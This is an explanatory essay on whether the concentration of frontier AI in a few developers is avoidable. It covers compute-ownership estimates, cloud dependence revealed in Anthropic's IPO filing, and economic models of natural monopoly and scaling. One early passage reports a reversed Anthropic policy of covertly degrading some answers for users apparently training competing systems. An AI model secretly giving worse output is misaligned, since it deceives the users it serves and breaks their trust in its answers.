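# Is the Concentration of Advanced AI in a Few Developers Avoidable?

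## What would it mean for concentration to be necessary?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a concentrated industry. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models, and people in the field call both the models and the companies *frontier*. The models run on specialized chips, many of which Nvidia designs. The chips sit in data centers that belong largely to an overlapping group of companies called the *hyperscalers*, which are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

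Writers disagree about whether the world could have avoided this concentration or could still reverse it. Some trace it to the technology itself, others to economics, law and corporate decisions, which people can change. They often argue about different questions, because "concentration" and "inevitable" each have several meanings.

### Making and running a model

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behavior depends on its *weights*, billions or even trillions of numbers that the developer obtains by training the model rather than by writing them by hand. In *pre-training*, the first and usually largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or fragment of a word). An algorithm compares these predictions with the actual next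 token and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Over trillions of tokens, this gives the model a broad command of language and facts.

*Reinforcement learning* comes later. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a programming problem, a grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce answers or actions.

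All of this uses *compute*, or computing power. Engineers count it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication) or in chips. Since chips differ, a common unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100. As a rule of thumb, pre-training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Once the model is trained, generating one token takes about 2 × N FLOP.

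Pre-training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 working at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need about 475 years, and 10,000 of them would need about two and a half weeks. Once trained, the model can run on a single server with a few of the same chips. Few organizations can afford to train such a model, but many could run it if they had the weights.

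Each of the 10,000 chips handles part of the data, and in the usual method they must pool their corrections before the next step can begin. Developers therefore pack the chips close together and join them with very fast links.

### What can be concentrated

Several parties can have control over such a system. A chip maker decides whom to supply and in what order. A data center's owner decides who can rent its machines. The developer chooses the training data, shapes the model's behavior and, at most frontier companies, keeps the weights secret. Whoever sells access to the model sets the terms of use and can close accounts.

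One company may hold several of these positions. Google, for example, designs chips, owns data centers, trains frontier models and sells access to them. Investment links companies that hold fewer positions. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report from a research group critical of the industry, lists Microsoft as a backer of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google as backers of Anthropic.

| What can be concentrated | What to ask | How it can differ from the rest |
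|---|---|---|
| Development | How many organizations can train a frontier model? | Many organizations can build one model together |
| Ownership of compute | Who owns the chips and data centers? | An owner can rent all of its chips to others |
| Use of compute | Who decides what the chips work on? | One developer can fill the machines of several owners |
| Provision of services | How many companies sell access? | Many companies can host one developer's model |
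| Control of weights | Who can copy, alter and run the model? | A developer can publish the weights |

The online essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* makes a similar division between development, the provision of services, and control over the tasks that AI systems perform. It argues that the first two can be highly concentrated while the third stays diffuse, since many users each direct the model to their own ends. One commenter objected that these form a chain of dependence, because whoever holds the model and the hardware can cut everyone else off, and probably would in a crisis. The author replied that Amazon could in principle seize the servers it rents out, but it depends on its customers' payments, and contracts bind it as they bind a bank that holds deposits. The author also granted that users' control might turn out to be illusory, for instance if a government nationalized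 the industry.

A recent episode partly supports both sides of that exchange. Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, recounts that Anthropic adopted a policy that could degrade some answers, without customers being able to see the change, when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. That invisibility supports the commenter's point. Anthropic reversed course after researchers protested, which supports the author's point.

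A person who holds the weights does not depend on how such protests end. O'Reilly's *Why open source matters for AI* adds that each new generation of frontier models moves more of a product's behavior from settings that outsiders can edit into the weights. If so, directing a model through its service gives a user less and less of the control that holding the weights would give.

### Required, or merely compatible

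In the 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that some technologies require a particular arrangement of power, while others are strongly compatible with one but do not require it. His example of the first kind was the atomic bomb, which he said even a democratic society has to keep under a centralized and rigid chain of command. His example of the second was solar energy. Its advocates say that it suits a decentralized society because communities can build and manage it on a small scale, but a single utility can also own a large solar farm.

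Winner then asked whether the arrangement is required only within the technical system or also in the society around it. A ship in a storm may need one captain, but that is not a reason to govern the passengers' city the same way. Similarly, a large training run needs machines that work in step and someone with authority over the design. It does not follow that only a few companies can own such machines, or that the authority must belong to a private firm.

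The best-known example in Winner's essay was of another kind. Robert Moses, who built New York's parkways, supposedly made the bridges over them too low for buses to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the Long Island beaches. Bernward Joerges (1999) showed in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that the story fails, because American parkways barred buses and other commercial vehicles anyway, and people could reach the beaches by other roads. He concluded more broadly that the power of built things lies in the rights that govern their use, and hardly ever in their physical form.

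The correction doesn't affect the bomb example, since the bridges were an example of deliberate design, not of strict requirement. But Joerges's wider conclusion is a useful check on claims about AI. The weights of a frontier model are a file, which is easy to copy. If only one company has them, the explanation is secrecy, security and property law. A shortage of chips is a different sort of limit, but even there it matters how much of the shortage comes from the difficulty of manufacture and how much from contracts and export rules.

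### Four meanings of "inevitable"

The strongest claim is that physics and engineering require concentration, which in Winner's terms is a strict requirement. On this view, nobody can produce a frontier model without an enormous amount of compute under one owner's control. A single model trained jointly by many independent owners and as capable as those at the frontier would refute the claim, even if it cost ten times as much to train, because the claim is only about whether such training is possible. The absence of such a model so far is weak evidence for the claim, since few people have spent serious money trying.

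The claim also conflates two ideas, that training needs a large, tightly linked cluster and that such a cluster needs a single private owner. The language model BLOOM needed the first but not the second. Slater and Masiello (2023) report in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from ‘Big Tech’?* that more than 1,000 researchers collaborated on it for a year and trained it in 117 days on a supercomputer that French research institutions operate, with a grant worth about €3 million. BLOOM was not built to compete with commercial models, so it doesn't refute the claim for frontier models, but it does show that a large, loosely organized group can share one machine.

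Competition could produce concentration even where it isn't technically necessary. If larger training runs make better models, and customers move to the best model, the companies that can raise the most money pull ahead. In the extreme case the result is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more firms could. A lasting market in which many independent developers stay at the frontier and cover their costs would refute this claim. So would evidence that the advantages of size level off while the market is still large enough for many firms. An expensive demonstration project would not. Antitrust law, public funding and the terms on which cloud companies must sell also affect which companies survive, so a market that concentrates under today's rules might not do so under others.

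According to a third group of arguments, rivalry or safety requires concentration, because only a few giant developers can keep a country ahead of its rivals or because a dangerous technology is safer in few hands. These arguments concern what people ought to do, or will feel forced to do. They presuppose that dispersal is possible, since otherwise there would be no need to prevent it. The argument from rivalry would fail if a country with many developers proved just as strong, or if the rivals could agree on limits that both could check.

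The safety argument for concentration would fail if rules could contain the danger without restricting the number of developers, or if concentration were itself the greater danger. The essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues for the second possibility. It claims that if AI becomes powerful enough to threaten catastrophe, restricting the models could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. This does not show that dispersal would be safe, but it means that anyone who defends concentration on safety grounds has to compare the risks of dispersal with those of concentration.

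Lastly, past decisions may have made concentration hard to undo. The leading companies have already built data centers, signed contracts for chips and electricity, hired researchers and won users, all of which a newcomer lacks. The AI Now Institute traces this to around 2012, when it became clear that existing algorithms improved a great deal with more data and compute. The companies that already had both moved quickly to hire the talent. Their laboratories came to dominate the leading research conferences, and research shifted towards methods that favored companies with large amounts of data and compute. The institute calls the result a "path dependency" but denies that it is the only possible path.

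Here, necessity is a matter of degree, measured by how much a new company or public body would have to spend to acquire what it needs to develop advanced AI. If investors or taxpayers would accept that cost, concentration is only weakly necessary. If the cost rises every year, the case that concentration is necessary gets stronger, even if no law of nature requires it.

### Who holds which view

Writers more often describe concentration as a strong tendency than as inevitable. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog essay, bases its argument on scaling laws, the observed patterns in how models improve as developers add compute and data. Because more intelligence takes more resources, AI systems have moved into ever larger data centers, whereas the computers of the 1970s were getting smaller and spreading out. The few parties that can afford such systems might capture all the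 economic value the systems generate, and the essay raises the concern that concentrated power could be the "default path". Calling concentration a default is a weaker claim than calling it necessary, because a default is what happens if nobody acts.

Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* grants that centralization of the models "may be inevitable" because of capital requirements and economies of scale, but denies that the same companies must also store their users' personal data and histories. The concession is a claim about competition, and it covers only the model layer.

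Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also argues from the market. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared the AI industry to cloud computing, which has three or four sellers and very high barriers to entry, though he said AI products differ more from one another. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reported the same month that he was uneasy that power had become concentrated almost overnight and by accident. If the concentration was accidental, it could presumably have turned out differently, although that does not make it easy to reverse.

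Other writers call the outcome a choice. In the AI Now Institute's *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West points out that "AI" has meant expert systems, robotics and neural networks at various times over almost 70 years, and concludes that nothing about its present course is inevitable. The economist Daron Acemoglu holds the same view of technology in general. In *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (2024), published by Groupe d'études géopolitiques, he argues that the gains from technical progress have depended on institutions, the type of technology and who controls it.

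Acemoglu and his co-author Simon Johnson acknowledge that the choice is hard. In their 2023 essay *Big Tech is bad. Big AI will be worse*, they write that generative AI takes more money than textile factories and steel mills did. Karl Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in monopoly, and they think he was wrong about the nineteenth century because new firms, trade unions, wider political representation and regulation emerged to check the owners' power. They add that those forces are now weak or missing. In *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, an excerpt from their book *Power and Progress*, they describe how the problem reinforces itself, since redirecting technology takes a variety of innovation strategies, which becomes less likely when a few firms dominate.

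In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argue that AI became centralized because the leading laboratories aim to surpass human abilities and to build machines that work autonomously, and these aims lead to centralization in practice. If people judge a system by the intelligence it shows on its own, then progress means putting more resources into the machine and involving fewer people. Their example is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. By their account, Microsoft invested $1 billion in its development in a single year, through an organization with about 150 employees. As alternatives, they point to technologies that extend human cooperation, such as the personal computer, the internet and Wikipedia.

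Siddarth and colleagues themselves expect centralization if the goal is a general system that outperforms people. They disagree with the pessimists about whether society can choose another goal. *Book review*, a post about *Power and Progress* on the economics blog Noahpinion, doubts that it can. The post finds little support for the book's central claim that society can push entrepreneurs to steer innovation towards helping workers instead of replacing them.

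In Prospect's *AI's biggest secret* (2025), Acemoglu recommends models for specific domains over large general ones and cites AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. But AlphaFold came from DeepMind, a Google company, so even a specialized model that is very useful to scientists everywhere can come from one of the same few developers.

### Alternatives, and what counts as matching

Another possibility is to keep the goal of powerful general models and change who builds or holds them. *Decentralized training* means training one model on machines that belong to many independent owners, usually over the internet. It would spread both development and the use of compute. *Multi-site training*, in which one owner links its own distant data centers, solves some of the same engineering problems but leaves control with that owner.

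*Open-weight models* are models whose weights anyone can download, with or without the data and training code. The IMF's *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a possible future in which such models give small businesses production technology they could not otherwise afford. Open weights let more people run and modify models, but they spread development much less. Slater and Masiello note that everyone who built on Meta's LLaMA inherited the design decisions Meta had made in pre-training. Other developers can also catch up by *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, but someone must first build the stronger model.

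Developers may also be able to combine smaller models, for example by sending each question to a specialized model or by pooling several answers. A smaller developer could then build each component, and the difficulty would be making the combination as good as a single large model.

Whether any of these succeeds depends on the standard. Let F(t) be the capability of the best frontier model at time t, and A(t) that of the alternative. *Parity* means that the alternative is at least as capable as the best current model, so A(t) ≥ F(t). A *capability lag* of L months means that the alternative matches the frontier of L months ago, so A(t) = F(t − L). The most modest standard is *good enough for a purpose*, which means that A(t) ≥ T, where T is the capability the task requires.

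Slater and Masiello make the same distinction in terms of markets. They suggest that in some uses suppliers compete on relative quality and the best model wins, but in others a model only has to pass a threshold, after which price or marketing decides which one sells. A clinic that wants its notes transcribed needs only a good enough model, while a bank whose attackers have the newest model may well need the best. The writer and technologist Anil Dash (2026) suspects that many small, independent AI tools already serve their niches well but go unnoticed because they lack large advertising budgets, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

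The standards are connected. If the lag stays at L months and the threshold T is fixed, the alternative passes every threshold L months after the frontier does, so keeping a constant lag is enough. This guarantee disappears when T moves, as when the task is to outdo someone using the frontier model. Then the length of the lag matters, and sometimes the alternative needs parity. Measuring capability with a single number is also a simplification, because the same open model can match the frontier at translation and be a year behind it at scientific research. It can therefore meet a standard for one use and fail it for another.

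## How concentrated is advanced AI today?

Chip manufacture is the most concentrated layer of the AI industry, followed by ownership of compute and then use of compute. Most available figures come from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on the inputs to AI. The companies disclose little, so these figures are estimates, and some are much more reliable than others.

### Chips

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and that Google and Amazon design much of the rest. Developers' disclosures about training are consistent with this. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, which covers the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026, reports that many of the leading American and Chinese developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips, but few besides Google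 had used Google's chip, the TPU.

Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Google decides the TPU's architecture, and the chip company Broadcom turns it into a physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. *The State of the AI Market in Wartime* (Heffernan, 2026) describes the whole supply of AI chips, whether designed by Nvidia, its rival AMD or the hyperscalers, as passing through a small number of TSMC factories and packaging lines. A buyer who switches from Nvidia to TPUs may escape Nvidia's prices but still depends on TSMC's capacity. *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times) reports that Anthropic has told investors TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand.

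Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so researchers can track them using customs records. Epoch AI used these records to estimate in October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China had about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the compute, because it relies more on weaker chips and American export controls limit what it can buy.

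### Ownership of compute

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, mostly in TPUs, or roughly a quarter of the total (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. That is about half of what the customs records suggest, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. Epoch AI starts from chip makers' sales and leaves out smuggled chips.

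Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips each customer buys, but it has said that its largest cloud and hyperscale customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to divide that half among the customers. The analysts estimate, for example, that Microsoft accounts for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data center products make up about 88% of that total, so Microsoft's share of data center revenue is about 21%.

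The researchers then compare the result with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at its 2024 level of 11%, Nvidia's products would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI boom. That seemed unlikely, so they raised the share to about 13%. Finally, they simulate many combinations of plausible chip totals and shares, and report the median and the range containing the middle 90% of results.

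The combined 71% is probably more reliable than the share of any one hyperscaler. Nvidia disclosed roughly how much the group buys, and if the researchers attribute too much of that to Amazon and too little to Google, the total stays the same. The upward trend is less certain, because Nvidia said its other customers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026.

The unit of measurement adds further uncertainty. H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak rate of simple 8-bit operations, but a chip that runs AI agents also needs large, fast memory and good links to other chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that world capacity grew 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026 in H100-equivalents, but 4.6-fold by an index of how many agent requests the chips could serve at once. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips provide 50% of capacity by the first measure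 and about 73% by the second, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on the same data. Companies that own many Blackwells can therefore run more agents than their share of H100-equivalents suggests. However, the index can overestimate capacity. In a test with the Chinese model Kimi K3, a Blackwell chip handled only about half the predicted load.

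### Use of compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five frontier developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, on chips they owned or rented. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
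| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that the evidence behind these rows varies a lot. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, which Epoch AI converts into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives 1.64 million chips, which is close to the first estimate. The estimate for Anthropic starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure from a memo that its competitor OpenAI wrote for investors.

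The DeepMind estimate is Google's 4.98 million H100-equivalents multiplied by the share already running (69%) and then by DeepMind's share of those (46%). The 46% is largely guesswork, since Google has said only that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute, although Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI. The researchers call their estimate for Meta's frontier laboratory "vibe-sy", since Meta also needs chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see.

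Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running, and the medians in the table add up to 38% of that. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the medians add up to 51%. The 51% figure is somewhat too high, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. The remaining compute probably serves smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and work in biology and robotics.

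This is evidence that the leaders have not yet used up the physical supply of compute. A laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, and others held several million. But much of that compute belongs to the same hyperscalers, and much of it is tied up in long contracts, so nobody can simply collect it and start training. The share the leaders don't use also lets them grow faster than the rest of the industry for years before they need chip makers to speed up production.

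### How fast the leaders could absorb the rest

OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers what happens if two leaders start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so after t years it is

20% × (4/3)^t.

That gives a share of 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five, doubling about every 2.4 years. The share would pass 100% midway through the sixth year, so at least one of the two growth rates has to change before then.

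Small changes in those rates matter a lot. The world's total may already be growing more slowly than the illustration assumes. Li's figure for the year to mid-2026 is 2.6-fold, and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leaders may slow down too. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold in 2024 and 2025. The table applies the same formula to other rates.

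| Leaders' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years from 20% to 40% | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3× | 2.6× | 4.8 | 9.7 |
| 3× | 3× | never | never |

If the extrapolation fails, money is the most likely reason. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) estimates that the four largest hyperscalers plan about $730 billion of capital spending in 2026. It also cites a Goldman Sachs projection of $764 billion for all five hyperscalers, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. These totals include non-AI spending, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

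The four largest hyperscalers may spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their underlying businesses will bring in, according to an analyst cited in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026). Klein (2026) calculates in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that American businesses spent the equivalent of 2.5% of GDP on computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the average from 2009 to 2024.

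Once the leaders use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total. Epoch AI estimates that for it to keep quadrupling at that point, AI capital spending would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Two doublings would raise spending from Klein's figure of 2.5% of GDP to roughly 10%. Such growth is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

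The leaders' growth could also falter earlier. Their customers might spend less, open-weight models might take some of their business, or Google and Meta might keep more of their own chips. The trend for OpenAI rests on only two years of data.

### Dependence on the cloud companies

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google. Anthropic's rental terms became public in October 2026, when it filed the documents US law requires before a public share sale.

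The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models and keep a fee. Sales through Amazon and Google grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Including Microsoft, the share was 48% in the first half of 2026. Amazon also holds an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic, and Google at least 6.6%, according to Hindustan Times. Their agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each company can waive its own cap.

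Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity, according to an amended version of its IPO filing described in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Together, these commitments equal about six years of Anthropic's revenue at the pace of the second quarter of 2026. Including other suppliers, Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, while many of its own customers can leave with little or no notice (*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Herrera and Kahn, 2026).

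Anthropic acknowledges in its IPO filing that the cloud companies can see its pricing and could favor their own models, and that moving its work elsewhere would be "costly, time-consuming". Its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, is less secure because either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice from early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. SpaceXAI, a competing frontier developer, could then withdraw a large part of Anthropic's compute.

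The suppliers depend on Anthropic as well. If half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 came from Amazon's Trainium2 chips, as Epoch AI thinks plausible, Anthropic was using about 58% of all Trainium2 capacity. Amazon would have struggled to find another customer of that size. Anthropic also uses chips from Google, Nvidia and AMD, which limits its dependence on any one supplier.

The distinction between companies that own AI chips and companies that rent them is starting to blur. Anthropic has agreed to lease TPU equipment from Broadcom for about $161 billion, and Klein writes that the AI laboratories are becoming hyperscalers themselves. If so, the five hyperscalers' share of ownership could fall without AI becoming less concentrated, because more of the chips would belong to companies that already lead in development.

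### Frontier models

The five developers in the table probably have the most compute, but not necessarily the best models. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at programming with AI agents and that Meta was spending heavily to catch up. So the frontier for a particular skill can include fewer than five companies.

American developers' lead over Chinese developers is much smaller in users' votes than in training compute. On Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese model scored 1,464, according to figures from Stanford's AI Index cited by Heffernan. Arena's scale works like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means winning about 56% of the votes. American developers had roughly 16 times as much training compute as Chinese developers.

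However, votes on everyday questions may understate the difference. A joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest American frontier models. The gap between open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and the frontier is a separate matter from the number of companies leading the frontier.

### What market shares reveal about necessity

Some of these facts are relevant to claims that concentration is inevitable. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier on rented machines, so a developer doesn't have to own data centers, but it does need investors who will back enormous contracts. China has a small share of the world's compute partly because of American export law, so chip technology alone can't explain how compute is distributed.

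It is much harder to infer the cause of a figure such as 71%. The hyperscalers might own that share of compute because only companies of their size can run it efficiently, or because they had the most cash and the most data centers when demand took off. Either explanation is consistent with the same share, so telling them apart requires knowing how costs change with size and whether the owners of the remaining compute could afford to train a frontier model.

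## Do the costs of training leave room for only a few developers?

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, give the fullest economic argument that AI tends towards concentration. They saw fierce competition when they wrote, but argue that developers' cost structure could later reduce the number of competitors.

### Why size is an advantage

A developer pays for most of a model before selling any of it. Pre-training costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion do. Adapting the model to a particular use adds a smaller fixed cost, and each answer costs little to produce. The average cost per customer therefore falls as the number of customers grows. If staying at the frontier costs $10 billion a year and serving each customer costs $50, a developer with 100 million customers spends $150 on each. One with a billion customers spends $60 and can charge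 prices at which the smaller developer would lose money.

The same model can also edit text, plan holidays and check computer code, so the developer spreads one fixed cost over many kinds of product. Economists call this an economy of scope. A company that trains a large model only for lawyers has to recover the whole cost from lawyers.

Newcomers also have to compete for scarce researchers, who like to work with plenty of compute and strong colleagues. A new company therefore often has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. That premium matters because research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, according to a 2024 study by Epoch AI.

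Companies such as Google and Meta have an advantage in data because they can train on material from their own platforms. Other sites increasingly block the programs that collect text for training, and Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, objects that pre-training draws mostly on public text that any team can process. He argues that any advantage in data comes from what a company gathers later, while working with particular customers. Developers can also ease a shortage of data by generating training data with existing models, but this requires more compute.

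Vertical integration, in which one company operates at several stages of production, could shut rivals out. A cloud company with its own models can give those models priority on its chips, and a company that sells office software can build its own model into that software. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* points out that Anthropic's cloud suppliers also compete with it. But integration can also lower prices, because a supplier and its customer each add a profit margin when they are separate companies, while a merged company adds only one.

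A lead can also reinforce itself. Users' questions and corrections provide training data that improves the model, which attracts more users, and habit keeps those users from leaving. A developer with a better model can also use it to write code for the next one, and so may improve faster than its rivals. If these effects are strong enough, the market *tips*, meaning that one company's lead grows until the others give up. Korinek and Vipra see a precedent in the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where, after years of heavy losses, competitors dropped out and left one or a few dominant companies.

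They also explain the limits of the comparison. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. User data is also not the main source of improvement in models. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who has shown that a data feedback loop of this kind can even favor the laggard if the value of additional data falls quickly enough. The strongest remaining reason to expect tipping is AI's contribution to its own development, but this lets the leader pull away only if further progress doesn't become harder too fast.

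### One firm would be cheapest

Korinek and Vipra write that rising investment requirements create a growing force towards natural monopoly. The formal definition is as follows. Let C(q) be the lowest cost at which a firm can produce the quantity q. A market that demands the quantity Q is a natural monopoly if

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₙ)

for every way of dividing Q among two or more firms.

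Suppose each firm has a fixed cost F and a cost c per unit. One firm can then produce the market's total output Q for F + cQ, while n firms produce the same output for nF + cQ, which is (n − 1)F more. If F is $10 billion a year, five frontier developers together spend $40 billion a year more than one would.

By this test frontier AI is a natural monopoly, but so is almost anything with a fixed cost and cheap copies. Writing one novel and printing it for everyone would cost less than writing many, but the definition assumes that the firms' products are interchangeable, and readers want different novels. The definition also concerns only which arrangement is cheapest. Several firms can survive in a market that one could serve at lower cost, and customers may be better off paying for the duplication than paying a monopolist's prices.

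### How many firms can break even

Whether several firms can survive depends on how much money is available to cover their fixed costs. Suppose that the industry earns $100 billion a year above its running costs, and that staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year. If M is the first figure and F the second, the number of developers that can break even is at most

M / F = 100 / 10 = 10.

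The industry has room for at most ten developers, and only if they share the money equally. If the leader takes half, the second developer half of what remains, and so on, the first four earn $50 billion, $25 billion, $12.5 billion and $6.25 billion, and only three cover their costs. Competition can also shrink the total. If the shares are equal but each additional developer lowers prices enough to cut M by 10%, a sixth developer would leave each with $9.8 billion, too little to cover its costs, so there is room for only five.

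In the extreme case, known as Bertrand competition, developers with identical products cut their prices to the running cost, and nobody recovers the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra thought the market in 2024 was close to this. Such a market can last only while money from outside it covers the cost of training. Investors may provide that money in the hope of later profits, and Meta could give its models away because it earns its money from advertising. The ceiling of ten does not apply to developers with that kind of support.

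The example also treats the $10 billion as given. The economist John Sutton studied what happens when firms choose how much to spend. His 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* distinguishes sunk costs set by the technology, such as the price of the smallest workable factory, from "endogenous" sunk costs, which firms take on to make their product more attractive, such as spending on research and advertising.

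If M doubles to $200 billion and F stays at $10 billion, twenty developers can break even. But a bigger market also makes a better model more valuable. Winning an extra 5% of the market now brings in $10 billion instead of $5 billion, so each developer has reason to spend more on quality, and its rivals have to follow. If this raises F to $20 billion, there is still room for only ten developers.

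A simple version of Sutton's model makes this precise. Suppose that a product of quality u requires a fixed cost proportional to u^β, that all customers agree on which product is better, and that firms enter until profits disappear. The number of firms N then satisfies

N + 1/N = 2 + β/2.

The equation does not include the size of the market. With β = 2 the solution is 2.6, so there is room for two firms. With β = 4 there is room for three, and with β = 10 there is room for six. When β is high, quality quickly becomes very expensive, so outspending competitors isn't profitable and more firms can stay in the market.

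Sutton's general result is that the biggest firm's share stays above some minimum, however large the market grows. This requires that quality come mainly from spending in advance and that a better product attract customers across much of the market. Frontier models largely meet the second condition, since a stronger general model tends to be better at many things. They meet the first less well than they used to, because many models now reason at length before they answer, which raises quality by using more compute on each question. A developer pays for that compute only when it has a customer.

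### Diminishing returns

AI developers know roughly how much quality additional compute will buy, thanks to scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential version in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised it in 2022. Both groups trained many models of different sizes and measured the *loss*, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words that actually come next. If a developer divides its compute well between a larger model and more data, the DeepMind results imply approximately

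L = E + k × C^(−0.15),

where L is the loss, C the training compute and k a constant. E is the part that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable.

Ten times as much compute cuts the avoidable part of the loss by about 30%, and halving that part takes roughly 100 times as much. Returns diminish steeply, but smoothly enough that companies can plan very large investments around them.

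These diminishing returns help followers. For example, a leader might have an avoidable loss of 0.20, and a follower with a tenth of the compute might have 0.28. If both multiply their compute by ten, their losses fall to 0.14 and 0.20, and the gap shrinks from 0.08 to 0.06. Korinek and Vipra report that the compute behind leading models grew about 4.1-fold a year over 15 years. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so the follower would match the leader's original loss in that time, or sooner if algorithms improve.

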